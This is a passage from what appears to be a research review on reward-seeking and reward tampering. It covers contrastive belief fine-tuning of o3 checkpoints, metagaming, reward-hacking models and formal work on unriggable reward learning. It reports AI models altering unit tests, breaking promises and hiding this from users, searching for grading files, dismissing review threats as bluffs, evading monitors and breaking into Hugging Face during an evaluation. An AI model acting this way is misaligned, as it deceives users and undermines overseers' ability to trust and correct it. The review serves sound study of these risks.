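Even if developers remove every explicit statement of a fact, the remaining hints may be enough for a model to recover it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a language model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. This was one of five tasks on which models inferred a hidden fact from evidence scattered across many documents.

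*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews related findings, including that models can describe the behaviour they are being trained to display. Being able to describe that behaviour is close to knowing what the grader rewards. Scores resemble the distances in the Paris experiment, since each one shows roughly how far an answer was from the grader's preference, and a model may be able to infer that preference from thousands of them.

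Such inference has limits. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) tests models on questions such as who taught A's father, which require combining two facts without writing down the intermediate step. Models learned to do this, but only with a lot of training data. A grader whose rule follows from several separate facts might therefore stay hidden longer, at least from a model that cannot reason in writing.

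### Knowledge of the reward process

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes keeping alignment research out of a powerful model's initial training, and withholding exact evaluation and red-teaming protocols even from the models that assist with that research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests filtering out text that predicts misaligned AI, citing a finding by Hu and colleagues that training on documents about reward hacking induces reward hacking. It also warns that this filtering could make models worse at helping with safety research, and suggests training a separate variant for that work under tighter security.

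*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a filter of this kind. A list of terms flagged 9.30 per cent of the documents in the main training set as general discussion of AI or negative portrayals of intelligent non-human beings, and the researchers replaced them with other documents. They then tested whether models chose aligned or misaligned actions in described situations, which measures a propensity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects propensities and knowledge differently. Precise facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A propensity such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, and filtering toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke. If they are right, a filter could hide the name of a test file much more easily than it could prevent a tendency to please whoever is scoring.

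*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes GRAFT, a method that concentrates reward hacking in a removable part of the model during reinforcement learning. Before removal, the model used trivial tests to hack its reward in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards, hacking of every kind fell nearly to zero, and the model still did the intended task better than before training. When the researchers instead penalised the hacks that a monitor detected, the model switched almost entirely to hacks the monitor could not detect. Similarly, an encoder trained against an adversary can retain a variable in a form the adversary cannot detect. GRAFT removes a behaviour, but the experiment does not show whether the model still contains information about how its grader works.

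No published study seems to have removed knowledge of the reward process from a model and then measured whether the model tampered less. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with documents describing their grader and one without, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. It would check at intervals how well each model could predict its scores and how often it exploited the grader's flaws. If the two models' predictions converged early in training, leaving out the documents would have only briefly delayed the second model's learning about the grader.

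## How language models reason about graders they cannot see

A developer who cannot remove a model's knowledge of its grader can still leave the grader out of the model's instructions. The model then relies on what it already believes about graders. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on how strongly such beliefs affect behaviour. The researchers gave models false beliefs about what a grader rewards, rather than trying to make them ignorant, and recorded how their behaviour changed.

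### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

A model that pursues high scores behaves the same as one that pursues the developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Their behaviour differs only when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. A model that scores well out of habit, without representing a grader, doesn't count as reward-seeking.

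To change these beliefs, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that treated a false claim as true, then used these documents to train the model they were testing. The first claims concerned matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes, or whether to build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a comprehension. The options in each pair are equally correct, so a model has little reason to switch unless somebody prefers one.

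Changing a single belief would not have been enough. A model that learns that its grader prefers double quotes may start using them because it infers that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and the other read the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

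grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses double quotes in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model favours users over the grader. Other pairs replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law.

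About 4,600 documents described each authority's preference. They did not describe how AI models responded, because a model might otherwise have copied the behaviour it read about. The coding tasks that followed did not state the grader's preference, so the model had to recall it.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the gap is more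 reliable for comparing versions of one model than for ranking a model's loyalties.

### Grader-following during o3's training

The main results come from four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI took them from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, and none had received safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it read about. The gap in the grader's favour clearly rose on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

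Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. In the test, the model needed a tool to finish a coding task, but a supervisor would grant access only if the model promised never to use the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
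|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentage points understate the contrast, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent can move only slightly closer to that limit. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. Højmark and colleagues report the coding-style results as logarithms of such odds ratios.

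The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when the leadership wanted the opposite. In the second column, for example, the documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished, so obedience to its developers does not explain the model's honesty there.

Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. Fine-tuning on documents that say the grader rewards completion therefore changed the rate little, but documents that say it rewards honesty changed it a lot. One would expect this of a model that already assumed graders reward completion. However, both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that this discussion alone made the models more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate well below its starting level.

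In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its grader would run unit tests, made the promise, broke it, and did not tell the user. In a second test, the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The two beliefs again produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

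The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents' contents more often in its reasoning, so it may have remembered them better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none accounted for the rise. They also found that models mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, and almost never mentioned those of users or the leadership. The gap therefore doesn't show whether a model overrides its developers' wishes or never thinks of them.

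These results come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. Five repeats of one setting on a smaller model gave results that differed by only 4 to 6 points, but the repeats shared more than 80 per cent of their documents and used an earlier version of the method.

### Models trained to reward-hack

A second comparison used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for passing unit tests, without checking how they passed. Both models learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems.

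Højmark and colleagues measured how often each model used comprehensions and averaged the grader's lead over its three rivals. Training to reward-hack raised this average from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The larger change in gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's independent impression that this model absorbed the training more deeply.

The documents did not mention the tricks that these models had learned, and a preference for comprehensions is unrelated to altering tests. The models therefore seem to have acquired a general tendency to satisfy graders along with a particular way of cheating. A developer who blocks the trick might leave that tendency in place. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training could be a sign that the grader is rewarding something its developers did not intend, but they have not tested this.

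### Searches for traces of the grader

Some models look for information about the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined transcripts from the early and late o3 checkpoints for signs that the model had looked for, or considered looking for, grading scripts, scoring guides or answer keys. They counted only tasks in which the model could run commands on a computer.

The models searched this way in between a quarter and a third of cases across five evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, with 507 transcripts per checkpoint. The late checkpoint searched more often. Some of these tasks placed a grading file in the model's workspace, and one version hinted at its location, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work. Both checkpoints also searched in a group of 13 evaluations designed to detect scheming.

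The count includes cases where a model came across the grading material while exploring and then read it, so a counted search does not show that the model intended to cheat. A programmer might also read the tests to find out what the program should do. But some models changed their work to suit what they found. One added code unrelated to the user's request because a hidden grading file checked for it.

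Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and an overseer who reads only what a model writes would miss such cases. On evaluations aimed at reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but chose their final action to suit one in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from Anthropic. A monitor that reads the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

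A more serious case began in an evaluation of hacking skills in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an independent investigation published on 26 August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer key. Some commentators describe the break-in simply as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR's account of the motive is inferred from messages and reasoning, so it is less certain than the record of what the agents did.

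### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

The researchers also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which requires no fine-tuning. This method detected reward-seeking but could not measure how much there was. Both o3 checkpoints shifted towards the stated grader. The fine-tuning experiments had indicated that the late checkpoint was more reward-seeking, but it did not consistently shift further than the earlier one.

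A likely reason is that a prompt in which a grader and a user openly disagree looks like a test. In some transcripts, models identified the prompt as a test and chose against the stated grader because they predicted that the real evaluator would approve. A reward-seeking model can therefore appear to side with its users when it is seeking approval from a grader that the prompt does not mention.

A small change to the prompt can reverse the results, as it did for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that has had safety training. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over OpenAI's leadership. Adding one line that encouraged the model to think about the purpose of the task changed these gaps to −5 and −9. GPT-5.5 reasoned about evaluation and oversight less than the late o3 checkpoint did, but it more often identified the conflict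 as a test and then chose against the grader, mainly when the conflict appeared in the user's message. Højmark and colleagues don't know why it reasoned less about evaluation and oversight, though they note that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training.

Models seldom expressed suspicion about beliefs that came from fine-tuning. The researchers ran an automated search of about 80,000 transcripts, manually checked those it flagged, and found one in which a model wondered whether the implanted information might be false. The search could detect only stated doubts. The researchers expect that more capable models may learn to recognise such beliefs as planted.

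### Metagaming

Højmark and colleagues built on an earlier study of the same o3 training run. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had increasingly reasoned about how someone might score or monitor it, even when the task didn't mention scoring or monitoring. OpenAI called this "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the task presents. For example, a model facing an impossible coding task might consider whether hidden tests will detect its workaround.

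Metagaming is broader than reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. It is also broader than recognising an evaluation. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over the training run, although the training included no such tests. On capability tests, this share stayed at zero, but metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

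Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In the task about falsifying a report, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did matter. In one test, reasoning about evaluation increased greatly during training when the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

When researchers asked directly, the later model was not much better than the earlier one at telling real tasks from evaluations. OpenAI suggests that training had changed how readily the model used its knowledge more than it had changed the knowledge itself. If so, a filter that removes facts about graders would address only part of the change.

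Safety training had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, metagaming on the impossible coding task fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In the test where high scores blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In the falsified-report task, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether this last result meant that the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

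Language models seem to reason about unseen graders only rarely in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03 per cent of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures include only written reasoning that a monitor flagged and a person checked.

### A toy environment and a dispute over terms

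The metagaming researchers later built a much simpler test, in which a direct instruction points to one answer and a hint about reward points to an odd number. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. It did so even when they wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, which the model decoded by reasoning alone.

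The late checkpoint still sometimes used the hint when told that the developers did not want it to, or that people would review every case in which it did. In some transcripts, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff. Because the hint was always in the prompt, this test shows which of two cues a model follows, but not how the model would behave if it had to infer everything about its grader.

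*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the July study, gives a similar example. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data described a grader that rewards even ones, a late checkpoint answered 4.

One critic of the metagaming study objects that a model cannot know how far its task extends. Suppose a prompt asks for a program and says that it must be correct. One author may think the model should not consider the later tests, while another expects it to think about them, as a student thinks about how an examiner will award marks. Both may write the same prompt, so the model has to reason about who wrote it and why to work out what the author expects. This reasoning could itself count as metagaming. On this view, the label partly reflects a researcher's unstated expectations.

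In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the definition needs work, but maintained that it describes a real behavior in the clearer cases, such as when a model avoids cheating because an unmentioned monitor might be watching. The researcher also pointed out that the study does not describe metagaming as harmful in itself or as a sign of bad intentions. The study found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious character, and successful reward hacking was very rare during that part of training.

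The objection applies to any single count of metagaming, because the count depends on where the person or program doing the counting draws the line. It applies less to the contrastive experiment, which compares behaviour under two beliefs and does not need to classify reasoning. The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but disputes how far this describes their everyday behaviour. In the critic's experience, current models rarely cheat in ordinary work, and they may pursue scores mainly in tasks that resemble graded exercises. The researcher thinks reward hacking is fairly common in everyday coding. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

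Another disagreement is about why a model seeks reward. It might seek a high score for its own sake, or to avoid retraining and so protect some other goal. One reader of the toy results argued that the late checkpoint must be close to the first kind, because a model with a hidden goal would not take such obvious bait. The researchers replied that nothing in its training so far had given it a reason to hide such behaviour, and that its reasoning was too tangled to show which kind it was. The measure of reward-seeking can't distinguish them either, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards when they expect to be graded.

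### Acting on a guess about the grader

A model can act on its beliefs about a grader it cannot see. Suppose a coding agent can write an honest solution that has a 50 per cent chance of passing however the grader works, or take a shortcut that always passes a fixed list of tests but never passes a careful review. If the agent believes with probability p that the grader uses only the fixed list, it expects the shortcut to pass with probability p. A reward-seeking agent therefore takes the shortcut whenever p exceeds 0.5.

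Hiding the grader helps only if it lowers p. It might do so for an agent that would otherwise have read the grading file and learned that nobody reviews the code. But if the agent has learned from years of similar training tasks that graders usually check only the tests, p stays high even when the agent can't read the file. The late o3 checkpoint fits this second case, since it broke promises at a high rate before any fine-tuning.

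A model's guess about how it is graded can also be wrong. Højmark and colleagues deliberately implanted false beliefs in models, and those beliefs changed what the models did. OpenAI notes that a model may correctly identify a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. A developer could therefore keep the real scoring rule secret and still have a model that tries to satisfy one it has guessed wrongly.

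None of these systems was an oblivious agent. They had no hidden utility function to consult as a black box, their weights retained the effects of past scores, and they faced no penalty for learning about a grader. Their searches therefore do not refute Garcia's claim that an agent with a knowledge penalty would choose not to investigate. They do suggest how large the penalty would have to be, because it must outweigh what the agent expects to gain from knowing how it is scored.

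The beliefs a model already has are a harder problem for the design. Garcia's penalty deters only further learning, and the o3 checkpoints had formed their expectations about graders before they began any of the test tasks. An agent built from such a model might start with a fairly accurate idea of what its designers score, and could keep using it. Training that gives no credit for influencing the reward process would also leave those beliefs in place, but it is meant to make them less useful for tampering.

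## Agents that cannot steer what they learn about their reward

An agent that learns its objective from evidence can gain by arranging for the evidence to favour an objective that is easy to satisfy. If the agent will form beliefs about its objective anyway, its designers could let it learn and try only to stop it from steering what it learns.

### Reward as evidence about a utility function

In Everitt and Hutter's "value reinforcement learning", reward is evidence about a utility function the agent does not know. The agent takes one action, which produces a state s. A person with the true utility function sees s and issues a reward equal to the utility of s. The agent observes a reward r, which differs from the issued reward if the action has interfered with the sensor.

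The agent makes two separate predictions about reward:

- B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe r in state s. This prediction allows for the condition of the sensor.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r. The agent gets it by adding up the probabilities C(u) of all the candidate utility functions u that assign r to s.

Suppose the diamond-pushing robot thinks that a rock in the goal area is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. It can push a rock in or wait, and waiting is worth 0 either way. It can also jam its sensor so that the sensor always reads +1. Everitt and Hutter use the same numbers in an example about a chess player that is unsure whether losing is bad.

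Without a constraint, the robot judges each plan by the utility function it will believe in after carrying out the plan. If it pushes the rock in and jams the sensor, it will read +1 with a rock in the goal area, which is consistent only with the second candidate. It will be certain that rocks are good, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to waiting. Everitt and Hutter show that such an agent always values an action at exactly the reward it expects to observe, so it has the same motive to tamper as a standard agent.

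Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if, in every state s that it thinks the action might produce,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

A jammed sensor breaks this rule, because B assigns probability 1 to a reading of +1, while C assigns it only 1/3. Pushing the rock in with a working sensor satisfies the rule but has an expected value of (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the robot waits.

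The proof that the motive disappears takes one step. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's belief in u after observing r is C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u assigns r to s and 0 otherwise. The average of this belief over the rewards the agent expects to observe is

Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u).

The constraint makes B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel, and the remaining terms sum to C(u). The value of an action is then Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over states and utility functions. This formula no longer contains the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying that reward. The agent still learns from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

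An attraction of the method is that designers need not list the actions that count as tampering, or find the sensor in the agent's internal representation of the world. They do need several assumptions to hold:

- The two predictions agree exactly whenever the sensor works.
- At least one available action satisfies the constraint.
- The sensor fails only if the agent deliberately interferes with it. The agent needs this to learn the true utility function, though not to lose the motive to tamper.
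- The agent acts once and receives one reward.

The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet. Everitt and Hutter suggest fitting C to B in a few states where the designers know that the sensor works. In their toy model, with 20 states, 7 reward levels and 10 candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. A standard agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor. Everitt and Hutter do not know how well the result holds if the two predictions agree only approximately, as they would in any large system.

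The constraint also permits some false readings. If the robot assigned the two candidates equal probability, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would satisfy the constraint, because both predictions would give each reading a probability of one half. A robot that acts only once gains nothing from the swap, but a robot that acts again after learning might benefit.

### The robot that can push its own lever

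Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function and pursue it at the same time. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each candidate reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h).

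The reward function that the agent ends up with therefore scores the whole history, including everything the agent did before learning it.

Armstrong's earlier essay *Reward function learning* uses a household robot to illustrate the problem. Two uncooked pizzas lie one square north of the robot's start, and a splash of mud lies one square south. The cooking reward function gives 1 for cooking both pizzas, and the washing function gives 0.5 for cleaning up the mud. Both subtract 0.05 per move. A lever two squares east sets the robot's objective to cooking, and a lever one square west sets it to washing. If the robot touches neither lever, each function has a probability of one half.

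| Plan | Value to the robot | Score for cooking | Score for washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then stop | 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Cook, wash, then stop | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Cook, then push the cooking lever | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Wash, then push the washing lever | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.35 |

The robot chooses the third plan. It steers its objective towards cooking because cooking yields more reward, whatever its owner wants. The plan is strictly dominated, because stopping as soon as the pizzas are cooked would score 0.15 more under either reward function. The robot makes three more moves to reach the lever only so that cooking will count in full.

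The same robot will avoid learning if learning would lower its score. Suppose the designers remove the cooking lever. The best plan that uses the washing lever scores 0.35, while doing both jobs without touching the lever scores 0.60. The robot therefore stays away from the lever, even if its owner put it there to ask for washing.

Armstrong and colleagues reproduced these failures with trained agents on a similar grid. Their robot could fetch money, worth 10 under a "banker" reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under a "doctor" function. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1. To find out which function was right, the robot could ask its father, one square away, or its mother, two squares away in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues counted the mother's answer as correct.

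When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the robot asked neither and took the money. It valued this plan at 4.9 because each function kept a probability of one half until the robot asked. Under the correct function, the plan scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the robot walked to the mother and back before taking the money, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. Its learning process counted only answers it had heard, even when it could predict them.

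### Two conditions on learning

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a learning process should meet. For the weaker one, let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point h_m in a history, the expected result

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The household robot's process fails this test, because its policy determines which lever it pushes.

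The stronger condition is that the right reward function depends only on the environment. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule gives the probability P(R | μ) of each reward function in each possible environment μ, and

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent then learns about its reward only by finding out which environment it is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever an agent plans to do, its future beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, must equal its current beliefs. The expected probability of R is therefore Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h_m), which does not depend on the policy. Everitt and Hutter's proof uses the same averaging argument.

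The example of the parents shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the robot asks, it will end up with each function half the time, so the process is unriggable. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the banker function certain, while asking the father makes the doctor function certain. A fixed rule would have to give the banker function a probability of both 1 and 0 in this environment, which is impossible, so the process is influenceable. In the experiment, the robot asked its father because he was closer. It expected to score 5.2, but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked her.

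An influenceable process can go much more badly wrong than this. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides both which colour a chess-playing agent plays and which colour it is rewarded for. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. This resembles the swapped sensor that Everitt and Hutter's constraint permits, except that the chess agent acts after it learns. Extending Everitt and Hutter's method to many steps would therefore require more than a guarantee that expected beliefs stay the same.

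Unriggability rules out the household robot's worst behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to score lower than some alternative under every candidate reward function. They also prove that every riggable process would lead an agent to make such a choice if the reward functions were suitably relabelled.

A further theorem is that every unriggable process has the same expected results, and so the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process on a large enough set of environments. This offers limited reassurance, because the matching process can have odd objectives. In the example of the two parents, if both would say "banker", its reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function.

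Whether a process passes either test also depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Asking a parent is uninfluenceable if the robot is sure that its parents agree, unriggable but influenceable if it thinks their answers are independent, and riggable if it knows that they disagree and how each will answer. A proof that a process is unriggable for an ignorant agent may therefore not hold for a better-informed one.

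An uninfluenceable learning process may still teach an agent the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* points out that a robot could learn what an adult wants and do the opposite, or take its orders from an infant who answers at random. Both processes are uninfluenceable, and so is one in which the robot never learns anything.

### Learning what it would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues give a general method for making a process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions to a new agent. The first is to maximise a reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent cannot affect. The second is to maximise the reward function that will be put in the envelope in an hour's time, which the agent can write itself. The third is to maximise the reward function that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The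 agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed off.

Formally, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and give each reward function the probability that the original process would have given it under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

This probability depends only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The default policy on the grid with the two parents was to walk straight to the mother. With the new process, the robot did not walk to her when it already knew her answer, and it fetched the stethoscope when she would have said "doctor".

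The construction cannot add information that the original process lacked. If the household robot's default policy is to push the washing lever, the repaired robot will always wash, because the levers never reflected what its owner wanted. Designers therefore need a default policy that would have led the agent to a reliable source. In the comments under his essay, Armstrong described the challenge as defining a policy for an agent that only learns and does not try to maximise anything. Designers must also define terms such as "ask" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to work out what would have happened.

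A second drawback is that people lose much of their ability to change the objective later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Feedback people give after the agent starts counts only as evidence of what they would have said under the default policy. If they change their minds because of something the agent did, an agent that follows its instructions correctly will disregard the change.

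This is awkward because people often do not know what they want until someone asks. Armstrong argued in the same comments that a single question about preferences can inform the AI about the person, help the person understand themselves, and lead the person to form new preferences. He considers the last effect essential because human preferences are contradictory and incomplete, but it also gives the AI a way to manipulate them.

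A commenter proposed separating the part of the system that learns values from the part that acts. The learning part would fit a model to human-labelled examples, without predicting how its questions might change people's answers. It would also never expect a series of questions to raise or lower the score of any outcome on average. Armstrong replied that this last requirement is unriggability, which the chess example shows is not enough. The separation itself might offer more protection, since a system that cannot predict the effect of its questions cannot plan to manipulate anyone with them, although it could still manipulate people by accident. *Reward function learning* suggests that designers might accept a small amount of rigging in exchange for other benefits, if they can measure and control it.

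### When the agent does not see its reward

An agent that pursues a counterfactual reward may never observe how well it is doing. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) studies what such an agent can achieve, starting with a case in which it cannot learn to do better than chance. The agent has two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The states look identical, and the agent does not know which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, the agent averages 0.5 per step however long it runs, while an agent that knew the answer would get 1.

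Kosoy solves this by letting reward depend only on differences that the agent could in principle detect. She describes a state by the probabilities of everything the agent might observe after each possible course of action. Reward must be a continuous function of those probabilities, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the weighted average of their rewards. She proves that for every such reward function, the agent can run an experiment that is certain to end eventually and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

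The experiment may destroy what the agent values. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants paperclips inside a closed box and uses levers on the outside to shape scrap metal. It can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal. To keep any paperclips, the agent must leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from earlier looks.

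Her main result limits the agent's regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. As γ approaches 1, average regret per step is at most a constant times the cube root of

(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)).

Here t is the longest expected duration of the experiment, τ measures how much worse off a bad starting state can leave the agent, and D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. The bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient agent does almost as well as one that knew everything. The corresponding bound for an agent that sees its reward has a square root in place of the cube root, so it shrinks faster. When γ rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, the square-root bound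 falls by a factor of about 22 and the cube-root bound by a factor of about 8.

The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, an experiment with a bounded expected duration, and an environment without irreversible mistakes. This last condition rules out environments where the agent can be destroyed. The agent must also see which state it is in, even though it does not know that state's reward. Kosoy gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight but has to find out which is heavier. The algorithm in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* alternates between ordinary work and experiments that estimate the reward.

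Kosoy's conditions alone do not prevent tampering. They require two states to have the same reward if both would produce the same observations whatever the agent did, so a perfect fake diamond is worth as much as a real one. Designers can discourage cruder fakes by choosing a reward whose experiment includes checking the camera, but a delusion box that no experiment could detect would still be attractive to the agent.

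Later work allows the agent to see some of its rewards. In a monitored Markov decision process, a second process, the monitor, decides whether the agent sees each reward. For example, the agent may stop seeing its scores when its supervisor goes home in the evening, although the task stays the same. The agent can sometimes affect what it sees. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the agent must press a button, and take a penalty for doing so, before it can see what either of two coins is worth. An agent that assumes the best about anything it has not seen values both coins equally, so it takes the smaller one because it is nearer and never presses the button.

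Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study cases where some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. Their algorithm explores to find the rewards it can observe, then assumes the worst about the rest. For example, it chooses gold bars over a path that leads to either a treasure chest or a snake if it can never see where the path ends. They prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible policy under these worst-case assumptions after a limited amount of experience. This policy may be far from the best one for the true rewards, since the path might have led to the treasure.

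The proof assumes that the monitor either reveals the true reward or reveals nothing, so it does not cover falsified input. It also offers little to an agent that never sees any reward, a case that *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls "hopeless". Such an agent would assume the same worst value for every outcome and have no reason to prefer one task outcome to another. The oblivious agent avoids this problem because it can ask its black box to score any state it imagines, but its knowledge penalty would discourage the experiments that Kosoy's agent depends on.

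## An agent that may query its reward function but gains nothing by changing it

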